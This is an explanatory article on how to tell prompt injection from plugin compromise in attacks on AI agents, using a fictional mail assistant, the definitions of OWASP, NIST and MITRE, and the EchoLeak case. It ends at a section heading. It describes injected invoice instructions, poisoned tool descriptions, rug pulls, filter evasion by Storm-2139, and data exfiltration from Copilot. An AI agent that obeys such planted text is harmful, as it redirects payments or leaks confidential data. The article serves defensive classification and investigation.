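# Prompt injection or plugin compromise: how to classify attacks on AI agents

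## How an AI agent takes in content, tools and installed components

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as sending mail or running code. An attacker can reach an agent through the text it reads during a task or through software installed in it. Security teams usually call an attack prompt injection when the model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in text it reads, and plugin compromise when an installed plugin is malicious or an attacker has altered it. The two categories overlap because an installed plugin is usually part software and part text for the model to read.

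A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that this text can contain useful instructions, but a separate process has to carry them out. In an agent, that process is an ordinary program, which developers call the host. The host gathers text and sends it to the model, checks the output for tool requests, and passes those requests on.

### One request, from instruction to action

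A small firm, for example, uses an agent as a mail assistant that reads incoming invoices. The firm has installed one accounting component in the assistant, which records bills and prepares payments. A component is anything that someone chooses to install in an agent or connect to it. An employee asks the assistant to enter the week's invoices.

Before the model produces any output, the host assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one time. It starts with system instructions from the deployer, the organisation or person who sets up the agent and decides what it may read, install and do. The tools come next. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, the host requests a list of tools from each connected program. Every entry has a name and a schema, which formally defines the parameters the tool accepts, and most have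 a plain-language description written by the tool's developer. The host includes the description because the model needs an explanation of what the tool is for. The employee's request comes last.

The model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement names a tool called "search" and passes it the query "otters". The mail assistant's first call requests unread messages from the mail tool. The host can pause here to ask the employee for permission. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call, so each host's developers decide whether to show a prompt.

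If nothing stops the call, the mail tool fetches the messages and returns them as a tool result. The host adds the result to the context window, which now contains text that the firm's suppliers wrote. This is untrusted content, meaning text or media that an outsider can create and the agent reads during a task. The model then produces a second call, to the accounting component, with the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account as arguments. The component's program records the bill and queues a payment. This is the action, and it has effects outside the conversation. The component returns a confirmation as another tool result, and the cycle continues until the model replies to the employee instead of producing another call.

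By the end, the context window holds text from the deployer, the employee, the developers of the tools and every supplier who sent a bill. The host can label the parts, but the model processes them as one body of text, and any part can affect the next call.

### Code that the model never reads

The accounting component also contains a program, but the program's code stays outside the model's context window. The model reads the tool's description before the code runs and the tool's result afterwards.

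Developers often want an agent to run code without reading it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a script that extracts the form fields from a PDF file. The agent can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF into the context window, which costs less than having the model do the work and gives the same result every time. But a script run this way could also copy files or open a network connection and still return a normal list of form fields. Someone watching the computer's network traffic might notice, but only the script's output reaches the model.

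Under a design principle in the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a connected server should receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This limits what is sent over the protocol, but a server running on the user's own computer may have other ways to get information, such as opening the user's files.

Content can also lead an agent to install a component. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for hotels in Berlin, finds a blog post about a corporate discount, and downloads a software library that the post suggests. The blog post is content, and the library becomes a component once the agent installs it. The paper treats both as runtime dependencies, with the post in a "data supply chain" and the library in a "tool supply chain". This reflects how much an agent takes in while it works, but it stretches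 "supply chain" well beyond its older meaning. If every web page counts as a supplier, an investigator can no longer tell from the term whether anything was installed.

### Three ways of extending an agent

Since 2023, developers have had three main ways to give an agent new abilities. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that each one removed a limitation of the one before, with some loss of control.

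| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | March 2023 to April 2024 | Since November 2024 | Since October 2025 |
| Who writes it | A developer with a web service to offer | Any programmer | Anyone who can write instructions in plain language |
| Who approves it | OpenAI, through automated and human checks before publication | Whoever installs it; the protocol requires no review | Whoever installs it; the major community marketplaces require no security review |
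| Where it runs | On the provider's servers | On the provider's servers or the user's machine | Instructions in the context window; scripts wherever the agent runs code |
| Permissions it inherits | Only the operations in its published manifest | Remote: the account access that the user grants. Local: often the user's own access | Those of the agent, often the same as the user's |
| What an outsider supplies | A description and the data that the service returns | Descriptions, results and, for a local server, a program | Free-text instructions, scripts and reference files |

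The original ChatGPT plugin was the most confined of the three. Its developer published a manifest, a small file with one description for humans and another for the model, and linked it to a typed list of the service's operations. Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation, and ChatGPT put the documentation for those plugins into the context window. The model used it to compose requests to the provider's servers, and no plugin code ran on the user's machine.

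Li and colleagues rate this design as protected on every property its specification determined, including the separation of instructions from data. The rating for separation seems generous, because the descriptions still entered the context window and OpenAI reported at launch that its own testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection". Review and remote execution contained hostile code much better than hostile text. The format never attracted large numbers of developers or users, and OpenAI shut it down on April 9, 2024.

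The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Before MCP, each application needed a separate integration for each tool. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the protocol. The standard has spread widely. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main developer kits.

Many people install MCP servers directly from public code repositories rather than through a store. A local server is a program that starts when the host runs a command on the user's computer, so even installation can do damage. Delimarsky (2025) warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that attackers could use one-click installation links to run arbitrary commands, and proposed that hosts get the user's explicit consent before running any installation command. A remote server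 puts no code on the user's machine, but its operator can change the program at any time. The protocol also allows the list of tools to change after the user has connected the server, so the model may later read tool descriptions that differ from the ones someone checked.

A skill is simpler to make than either. It is a folder with one required file of written instructions, often with scripts and reference documents. Under the Agent Skills standard, the host loads the name and description of every installed skill into the context window at startup. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and then follows them, opening further files or running scripts as needed. An outsider who writes a skill therefore supplies instructions that the agent is meant to obey, in a format with no boundary between instructions and data.

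A skill's permissions depend heavily on the product that runs it. Li and colleagues point out that a skill used through Anthropic's Claude API runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access, while the same skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs with the user's full local privileges. A skill's author can list the tools it may use. Claude Code applies this list when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. Users approve a skill once, at installation, and that approval still holds in later sessions and after the author has changed the skill's text. Anthropic recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the files of any others first, which leaves most of the checking to the person who installs them.

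### What "plugin" means now

The 2023 product has ended, but the word "plugin" is still used, with a new meaning. According to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026), OpenAI brought the word back for its coding agent, Codex, and then for ChatGPT, where the Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory on July 9, 2026. A plugin is now a package that can hold skills, an MCP server or both. In some products it can also hold hooks, which are commands that the host runs at set points in its operation without a tool call from the model.

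In August 2026, representatives of Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared format for such packages that specifies where the files go. Kirschner (2026) explains in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* that each host still handles permissions, sandboxing and checks on the publisher. The same package can therefore have quite different powers in two products.

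Approval also varies, even within one company. OpenAI reviews a plugin before admitting it to the public directory. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, later changes to skill text require a new package with its own checks and review outcome, while changes to the tools on a hosted MCP server go live once they pass automated checks. OpenAI scans those servers daily. Plugins with hooks cannot enter the public directory, though users of the Codex desktop app can install them by hand. OpenAI may not review plugins outside the directory. Its *Package your plugin* describes how anyone can build a catalogue of plugins, and Codex can load such a catalogue from an ordinary code repository.

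Claude Code works similarly. Installing a plugin can add skills, hooks and MCP servers to the user's machine, and Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official catalogues and off for third-party ones. Its documentation warns, according to Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges and that Anthropic does not control what they contain. The 2023 plugin had no such access to the user's machine, so anyone reading an incident report about a "plugin" needs to know which year's product it concerns.

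The accounting component in the mail assistant is a plugin of the newer kind. An outside developer wrote it, and the firm's administrator installed it and left automatic updates on. It contains a skill with instructions for booking invoices, and an MCP server that runs on the firm's computer with the bookkeeper's access to files and accounts. The invoices, by contrast, can come from anyone who knows the firm's email address.

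An attacker who changes a plugin's tool description to make the model redirect payments has both tampered with an installed component and put instructions that the model follows into its context window. Investigators will call this plugin compromise if they classify attacks by how the attacker's text arrived, or prompt injection if they classify them by what acted on that text.

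## What "prompt injection" and "plugin compromise" mean

"Prompt injection" is a term coined in 2022 for attacks on software that uses language models. "Plugin compromise" applies the much older idea of a corrupted software component to agents. Neither term has a single agreed definition. From 2023 to 2025, a prominent catalogue of attacks on AI used "plugin compromise" for a technique that did not require anything to be wrong with the plugin.

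### How prompt injection got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published several prompts that misled GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. One asked for a translation into French, but the text to translate contained an instruction to ignore that request and output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection".

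Willison was worried that developers building products on GPT-3 were joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed and sending both to the model as one string. Willison compared this to SQL injection, a long-standing weakness in websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

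Willison hoped that model providers would offer something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that OpenAI already had a model with two such slots, and that text in the data slot could still take control of it. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to having no reliable defence. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the original post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the models then available.

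In these early cases the attacker was the person typing into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone else could attack by placing instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve while working for an innocent user. They called this indirect prompt injection. It worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications the researchers had built on GPT-4.

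Greshake and colleagues listed many ways to deliver the instructions, including web pages, emails and text that a user copies from the attacker's site. They also listed code that a programmer imports from a public repository and that a code-completion model then reads. Imported code is a component, so the first description of indirect prompt injection already covered text that reaches the model inside software the victim chose to use.

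### Four current definitions

Security organisations have since written their own definitions of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software risks, defines it in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, includes a definition in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that it continues to revise. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published another in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research.

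| | What counts as prompt injection | Does it require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Input that changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways | No |
| NIST | Direct: the main user adds instructions to those of the developer. Indirect: a third party changes a resource that the model takes in while running | Yes |
| MITRE | Malicious prompts that make the model act in unintended ways, whether the attacker enters them, the model picks them up from another source, or an event triggers them | Yes |
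| David C | An application that mixes its developer's instructions with untrusted content and relies on the model to keep them apart | No, the flaw is there before any attack |

These definitions give different answers in borderline cases. Suppose an honest supplier adds a note to an invoice telling the bookkeeper about a new bank account. The mail assistant reads the note and changes the supplier's payment details, although nobody at the firm asked it to. OWASP could count this as unintentional injection. In one of its examples, an employer puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect AI-written applications, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a model to improve a CV. Under the NIST and MITRE definitions, the supplier's note is not an injection, because nobody attacked the firm. Under David C's definition, the assistant had the flaw before the invoice arrived.

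OWASP's definition is too broad for sorting attacks, since a model's ordinary mistakes are also unintended behaviour. David C's is more useful for reviewing a design than for explaining an incident. For explaining incidents, prompt injection is best defined as an attack in which the model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in its context window. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content or tool results rather than from the user. An investigator can then look for the attacker's text in the context window and for behaviour that results from it.

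OWASP and MITRE also disagree about how to classify jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop its safety rules. OWASP treats it as a form of prompt injection, while MITRE gives it a separate entry that also covers attackers who alter the model itself. An attack on an agent may not need a jailbreak. The mail assistant queues payments every day, so a payment to a fraudster's account may not look like a breach of any safety rule.

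### Where the SQL analogy breaks down

Willison's comparison with SQL injection has lasted. NIST says language models mix data and instructions, a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now calls the comparison dangerous.

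The objection is that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, so a parameterised query can enforce a separation that careless programming had lost. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some passages as data, train the model to give priority to instructions, or scan for suspicious text, but David C argues that all these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

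NIST and David C disagree less than this suggests. Both blame the lack of a boundary between data and instructions, and NIST also warns that current defences do not stop every technique. The analogy explains well how the attack gets in but is a poor guide to fixing the weakness, as Willison had largely recognised by 2023. David C's forecast is less certain than the diagnosis because it depends on how current models work, and future models might work differently.

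David C suggests another comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". In the mail assistant, the model is the deputy, and it is allowed to queue payments. A stranger who sends an invoice is not, but may be able to get the model to queue one. The accounting plugin then receives a valid request and carries it out as its developer intended, so replacing the plugin would not help.

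### What counts as a compromised component

The label "plugin compromise" comes from ordinary software security. Developers build most programs partly from other people's code. In the conventional arrangement Yang and colleagues describe, developers declare in advance which libraries they need, get them from identifiable vendors and can check them before the program goes into use. An attacker who corrupts one library can reach everyone who installs it.

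Attackers can do this in several ways. MITRE's catalogue includes tampering with a legitimate package and publishing a malicious one under a name that victims are likely to install. Some attackers register package names that language models tend to make up. Others publish a harmless package, wait until enough people use it, and then release a malicious version, which is known as a rug pull.

Plugin compromise is one case of component compromise, in which a component of any kind is malicious from the start or an attacker has altered it. A supply-chain compromise reaches the victim through the making, publishing or updating of a component the victim relies on. The two usually occur together, but an intruder who is already on the firm's computer could compromise the accounting plugin by editing its files there, without involving its supply chain. An accidental security bug makes a plugin vulnerable,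 but the plugin is compromised only if someone has changed it or built it to do harm.

Agents have widened the range of components that a supply-chain attack can compromise. NIST lists third-party plugins, alongside data and models, among the new dependencies that come with AI. In 2024, MITRE's entry on supply-chain compromise mentioned hardware, data, software and models. In March 2026, MITRE added agent tools as a separate category. According to MITRE, a poisoned tool may contain hidden code, malicious definitions or instructions, or responses designed to mislead the agent while it runs. Software security teams are already familiar with hidden code, but malicious instructions work the way prompt injection does, taking effect only when a model reads and follows them.

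### The technique MITRE used to call "LLM Plugin Compromise"

The MITRE catalogue entry formerly named "LLM Plugin Compromise" dates from October 25, 2023, seven months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins. Less than two weeks later, MITRE (2023) announced an update on generative AI, made with Microsoft, that included case studies from that year. One of them, "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak", described how an attacker could feed a malicious website through a plugin, take control of the chat and steal the conversation history. MITRE identified the weakness as indirect prompt injection. The harmful text came from the website, and the attack did not require tampering with the plugin.

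MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists the entry as "AI Agent Tool Invocation" in its September 2025 release notes, for a version with new material on agents, and gives "LLM Plugin Compromise" as its previous name. The definition in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers attackers who use their access to an agent to call the tools connected to it. They might retrieve private data, send requests to other services or run commands. The tools don't have to be malicious, and the attacker usually benefits when they work properly.

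In July 2026, MITRE revised the entry again to include cases where an agent opens another application through a link or a similar operating system feature, even if that application is not one of the agent's tools. This moves the technique's definition even further from what its original name describes.

The old name, "LLM Plugin Compromise", could mean either that an attacker compromised a plugin or that an attacker used one to compromise something else. Readers who find it in an incident report from before the change should check what happened to the plugin, because the label alone isn't evidence that the plugin was malicious.

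The term "supply chain" is ambiguous in the same way. Yang and colleagues include attacks on "invocation" in their tool supply chain. In some of these, the agent calls a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker has influenced, or uses more authority than the task justifies. The tool's developer, publisher and code may all be sound, so "supply chain" describes where the damage happened but doesn't identify a bad supplier.

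### Why the categories overlap

An attack can be both a prompt injection and a component compromise, because the first term describes the attack's mechanism and the second describes its route. The mechanism is how the attacker's material took effect, either through the model following text or through an ordinary program executing code. The route is how the material reached the agent, either as content read during a task or as part of a component.

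An attack on the firm's mail assistant could be prompt injection, component compromise, both or neither. If a fraudulent invoice causes the model to change a bank account, the attack is prompt injection, and every component may be sound. If an update to the accounting plugin contains code that secretly copies the firm's files, the attack is component compromise, and the model may play no part in it. If the update instead alters a tool description, as in the earlier example of redirected payments, both terms fit. If a fraudster sends a PDF that exploits a bug in the program that opens attachments, neither term fits, because the attack is an ordinary software exploit even though it happened to an agent.

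Not everyone accepts this division. Some treat all prompt injection as a kind of supply-chain attack, while others reserve the term "prompt injection" for material the user did not install.

### Is all prompt injection a supply-chain attack?

Yang and colleagues make the best argument for counting the content an agent reads as part of its supply chain. Developers choose a conventional program's dependencies before it runs, but an agent collects some of its dependencies while it works. A web page or email can change what the agent does next, much as a different library can change what a program does. The attacker becomes a "runtime supplier" who needs no access to the model, its system instructions or the computers that run it. There is some precedent for including data. MITRE counts training data as part of the AI supply chain, because an attacker can corrupt a model by corrupting that data.

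This is useful advice for a deployer, who should expect that an incoming email can influence the agent. It works less well as a classification. One problem is direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application, so no supplier is involved, even in the extended sense.

Supply-chain security also depends on being able to choose what to rely on. Because the firm chose its accounting plugin, it can put the plugin on a list, check who published it and keep to one reviewed version, which is called pinning. It did not choose the stranger who sent a false invoice, and it cannot list everyone who might send one. Yang and colleagues themselves describe an agent's dependencies as open-ended and impossible to enumerate. Training data is closer to an ordinary supply chain, since developers select and collect it before they build the model.

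The broader category does not remove the need for the older distinction either. Yang and colleagues place indirect prompt injection in their data supply chain, separate from tools, so an investigator still has to find out whether data or a tool carried the hostile material. The mail assistant's connection to the firm's mailbox is a component because someone chose to set it up, while the messages that arrive through it are content.

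### Can installed material be prompt injection?

The opposite position is that attacks through anything the user has installed are not prompt injection. Skills are the best argument for it, since the agent is meant to obey them. If a skill is malicious, the failure occurred when somebody trusted its author, not when the agent obeyed it, because the agent did not mistake data for instructions.

The official taxonomies give this view some support. NIST links indirect prompt injection to an attacker's control of resources such as documents and web pages, and mentions third-party plugins in a separate section on supply chains. OWASP also lists supply-chain risks separately from prompt injection.

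But two headings in a taxonomy can apply to the same attack. NIST mentions plugins in that section only as one kind of dependency, before discussing poisoned data and models. It does not exclude hostile text in a plugin from prompt injection. Its definition of resource control covers material the model takes in while running, which can include a tool description. MITRE is more explicit, since its supply-chain entry for agent tools includes malicious instructions.

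The position also excludes far too much if "anything installed" includes whatever comes through an installed tool, because agents read most outside content through tools. The malicious website in the ChatGPT case reached the model through a plugin, and MITRE still called the attack indirect prompt injection. To avoid this result, supporters would have to limit the position to text written by the component's author or by someone who tampered with the component.

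Defining "injection" narrowly, as data that a model mistakes for instructions, is coherent and gives a good reason to exclude malicious skills. But the label "plugin compromise" alone would hide the fact that the harmful part was a sentence in a tool description or a skill. An investigator might search the plugin's code for malware and find none. The broader definition of prompt injection draws attention to the harmful sentence, and the investigator can still record that it came from an installed component.

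### Using both labels

The third position is that the two labels are independent and may both apply. It has the best support because it follows from what each term describes. A malicious plugin can do damage through its code or its text, and text that manipulates a model can come from an email or a plugin update, so evidence for one label does not establish the other. MITRE's entry on agent tools fits this view well, since it puts hostile code and hostile instructions under one supply-chain heading. An attack that enters by that route can also meet MITRE's definition of prompt injection.

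The best objection to a double label is that it can hide the order of events. In the travel example from Yang and colleagues, a blog post leads an agent to download a software library. If an attacker wrote the post to steer the agent and also put malicious code in the library, the incident involves both prompt injection and component compromise, and the injection caused the agent to install the bad component. An incident also involves both if an attacker rewrites a plugin's tool description and the model follows it, but in that case the plugin was already installed and its description contained the injection. Someone who reads only "both" cannot tell which of these happened, and may not know whether to start with the content the agent read or the plugin it had installed.

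This is a reason to apply the labels to each step of an attack rather than to the whole incident. The blog post then counts as prompt injection, the library counts as component compromise, and the altered tool description gets both labels at a single step.

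## How to classify an attack step by step

An investigator can classify each step of an attack by answering four questions: what route the attacker's material took, what mechanism acted on it, what condition the installed components were in, and what authority any hostile text had in the context window. The investigator then tests the cause by checking whether the attack would still have worked if the component had not been malicious, and whether it would still have worked if the model had ignored the attacker's instructions.

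The procedure combines parts of several published schemes. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources, identifies 284 distinct attacks on agents, and describes an attack in six stages. The attacker inserts hostile material, the agent encounters it, and the model interprets it while planning what to do. The material then takes effect through an action, and its influence may persist or spread to other systems. The last stage covers detection, containment and recovery. Insertion and action can happen weeks apart and in different parts of a system, so an investigator should examine the insertion to identify the route and the action to identify the mechanism.

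Truong-Le and colleagues argue that common names for attacks mix up carriers, mechanisms and effects, and they propose recording each separately. Some schemes for prompt injection already do part of this. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) has one field for whether the attacker is the user and another for the channel, such as email or a tool's output. *PIAtlas* (2026) classifies the techniques in injected prompts and excludes tool poisoning and rug pulls, which it treats as matters of delivery or timing.

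Unlike *Agents of Chaos*, this procedure allows two labels for one step. Truong-Le and colleagues put every attack in exactly one of eight classes, according to its decisive mechanism. But while one class, prompt injection, is a mechanism, another, attacks through skills and the supply chain, is largely a route. They put hostile instructions in a tool description in a third class, for attacks on tools. Using a single class makes attacks easier to count, but it prevents us from giving such a description both of the labels it needs.

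Choosing one class is also difficult in practice. Two people working independently agreed on the class for about 79% of the 159 attacks they had both classified. They agreed much less on what counted as an attack, since only 164 of the 367 records they produced between them appeared on both lists.

### Did the attacker's material arrive as content or in a component?

The classification depends on who wrote the material and how it first reached the agent. Anything that someone chose to install or connect is a component, while an outsider's text is content, even if an installed tool fetched it. Li and colleagues make this distinction for skills, where an author can write hostile instructions into the skill itself, or a benign skill can retrieve a page that contains them. Text that a user types is also content.

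An investigator can search two sets of records for the earliest appearance of the hostile material. Installation records, update logs and saved package versions show what came with a component, while mail-server logs and the host's record of tool results show what the agent read.

This is harder when an agent keeps notes between sessions. Suppose the mail assistant reads a hostile invoice in March, saves an instruction from it as a reminder, and acts on the reminder in April. In April, the instruction enters the context window from the assistant's own memory, but the route is still content because the instruction came from an invoice. Such delays are typical of attacks on memory and stored documents. Truong-Le and colleagues recorded 34 of these attacks, and 31 took effect when the agent later retrieved the material.

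### Did the model follow text, or did a program execute code?

Almost every attack on an agent ends with a program doing something, so the classification depends on whether the model or a program acted on the attacker's material. If the model read an instruction and wrote a tool call to carry it out, the model acted on the material, even though a tool then processed the call. If a program ran the attacker's code, the model may never have read it.

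The best evidence comes from comparing the tool call with its effect. A harmful request in the call's arguments came from the model. If the call was normal but the tool also contacted an unknown server, the tool's program is the likely cause.

Researchers draw similar boundaries. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, separates instructions meant for the model from code that runs when an agent imports or sets up a package. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection as a way to start malware, but excludes conventional software exploits such as memory corruption, even in applications built on language models.

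Code can also reach a model as text. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) covers skills whose hostile part looks like ordinary code rather than a command. If the model copies that code into a script and runs it, the investigator should record two steps, the first carried out by the model and the second by a program.

Asking the model why it acted is not a reliable substitute for logs. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model under an attacker's influence can invent a justification afterwards.

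### Did every component behave as its legitimate author shipped it?

An investigator can compare the installed files with the publisher's copy, or with the version that someone at the firm reviewed. Comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files, will reveal any change. Matching files are not enough if the publisher is the attacker, so the investigator also needs to compare what the component does with what its publisher says it does. MITRE similarly defines a poisoned tool as one whose effects differ materially from what it is supposed to do.

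A tool used to cause harm is not necessarily malicious, because the attacker may have influenced only the arguments the agent sends to it, as in the "invocation" attacks that Yang and colleagues describe. An accidental security flaw in a plugin does not count as a compromise, because the plugin is still as its author shipped it.

### With what standing did any text enter?

The host labels parts of the context window by role, such as user request, tool result, or system-level instructions. An investigator needs a copy of the context window with these labels intact, because they show how the hostile text entered. Hostile text in a user request by the attacker indicates direct prompt injection, and in a tool result it indicates indirect prompt injection. Hostile text among the system-level instructions, where many hosts also put tool descriptions, suggests that someone changed the agent's configuration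 or one of its components.

Standing shows how the host treated the text, which may differ from how much trust the text deserved. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence against indirect injection, treats system instructions and tool schemas as trusted and tool results as untrusted. That works for a hostile email, but it would class a malicious plugin's tool definition as trusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) records the trust given to a source separately from whether a person could see the hostile instruction. In one of its cases, the user had trusted a skill that contained a hidden instruction.

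A model can also respond differently to the same words depending on their role label. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues that relabelled wrong claims in maths and logic problems. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points when the same claims appeared as messages from a user, a tool or memory instead of as the model's own reasoning. A rerun of an attack should therefore keep the hostile text in its original role.

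### Two checks on cause

Answering the four questions can turn up suspicious material, but it doesn't prove that the material caused the harm. For example, a hostile email may be in the context window while a malicious plugin steals the files on its own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an investigator cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. The remedy is to rerun the agent from the same point with one thing changed.

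In the component check, the analyst replaces the suspect component with an honest version, meaning one that does only what its publisher tells users it does, with any accidental bugs left in. If the attack now fails, it depended on a malicious or altered component.

For the text check, the analyst leaves the component unchanged and considers what would happen if the model ignored the attacker's instructions. If the attack would then fail, it depended on the model following them. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to debug agents, treating a step as responsible for a failure if replacing it and rerunning everything after it changes the outcome.

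Together, the checks have four possible results. In every mail-assistant variant in the table, the firm loses the same payment to a fraudster.

| Would the attack fail with an honest component? | Would it fail if the model ignored the attacker's instructions? | Classification | Mail-assistant variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Component compromise | An update to the accounting plugin changes the account number after the model has sent the correct one |
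| No | Yes | Prompt injection | An invoice contains an instruction to pay another supplier's bill into a new account |
| Yes | Yes | Both | An update to the plugin adds an instruction to a tool description, and the model enters the fraudster's account |
| No | No | Something else | A thief logs in to the accounting system with the bookkeeper's stolen password |

The bank statement looks the same in every variant, so the investigator has to work backwards from the payment. In the component-compromise variant, the host's log contains a tool call with the supplier's real account number, but the plugin's payment file contains a different one, so the number was changed after the model issued the call. Stopping the theft therefore requires restoring an uncompromised plugin, because making the model more resistant to hostile text would not prevent the change.

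In the prompt-injection variant, the tool call already contains the fraudster's account number. The plugin's files match the reviewed version, and an invoice in the context window contains both the number and the instruction to use it. An uncompromised plugin would have processed the call the same way.

In the variant with both labels, the tool call also has the wrong account number, but that number isn't in any invoice. It appears in a tool description that changed with the plugin's last update. Restoring the uncompromised plugin would have prevented the theft by removing the instruction in that description. The theft would also have failed if the model had ignored the instruction, because the model would have used the supplier's real account.

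The stolen-password variant leaves no tool call in the host's log, because the thief does not use the assistant. A real case in MITRE's catalogue began similarly, when a group called Storm-2139 used exposed customer credentials to get into accounts for AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group then reworded prompts to get past the service's safety filters, a separate step that needs its own classification.

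The text check must remove the attacker's instructions and leave the facts. Suppose a firm has told its assistant to pay every invoice into the account printed on it, and a fraudster sends a bill for goods nobody ordered. If the investigator deleted the whole invoice, the assistant would no longer pay, and the attack would look like prompt injection. But the assistant was following the firm's instruction, and the invoice only supplied false information. This is invoice fraud, so both checks should come out as "no".

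The definition of the problem used by He and colleagues excludes such cases when the user has authorised outside content to fully determine the harmful action. This exclusion is narrow. For example, a firm that lets each invoice supply its own account number has not authorised an invoice to redirect another supplier's payment.

AttriGuard, a system built by He and colleagues, runs something close to the text check. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard reruns the agent on versions of the outside text that weaken the commands but preserve the task's facts. It keeps the earlier history the same so that the runs do not differ for other reasons. If the proposed call disappears or changes by more than small differences in wording, AttriGuard treats it as a likely result of injection.

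In tests with four models and two benchmarks, no fixed attack succeeded. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The method used about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. The tests measured a live defence, so they show that the comparison is practical but not how accurately it would classify past incidents.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

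EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no access to Copilot or the victim's organisation and could only send an employee an email.

The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into an address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address without a click from the employee, and so passed the information to the attacker.

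In EchoLeak, the hostile text entered Copilot as a retrieved document, an email whose instructions the model followed when answering an employee's request. Copilot and its connections to company data were as Microsoft had shipped them, so replacing them with honest versions would not have stopped the attack. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the email's instructions, so EchoLeak was prompt injection without component compromise.

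The result stands even though a Copilot with stronger filters might have stopped the attack. The attack also got past a detector for injected prompts, a filter on links and a restriction on outside addresses, but these were weaknesses in a legitimate product. The component check is about an honest version of the product, not a more secure one. If better security counted as honesty, nearly every successful prompt injection would also be a component compromise.

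MITRE's account of EchoLeak is consistent with this classification. It divides the attack into twelve steps, including a prompt injection that the employee's later request triggered, and none is a supply-chain compromise.

Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. It became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers, so the evidence comes from a controlled demonstration rather than a known theft.

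The flaw's severity is less settled than its classification. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft assumed that the attack crosses from one security domain into another and slightly affects data integrity, while the database's score includes neither assumption. Information theft counts as serious in both scores, and neither score depends on whether a component was malicious.

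### The postmark-mcp package

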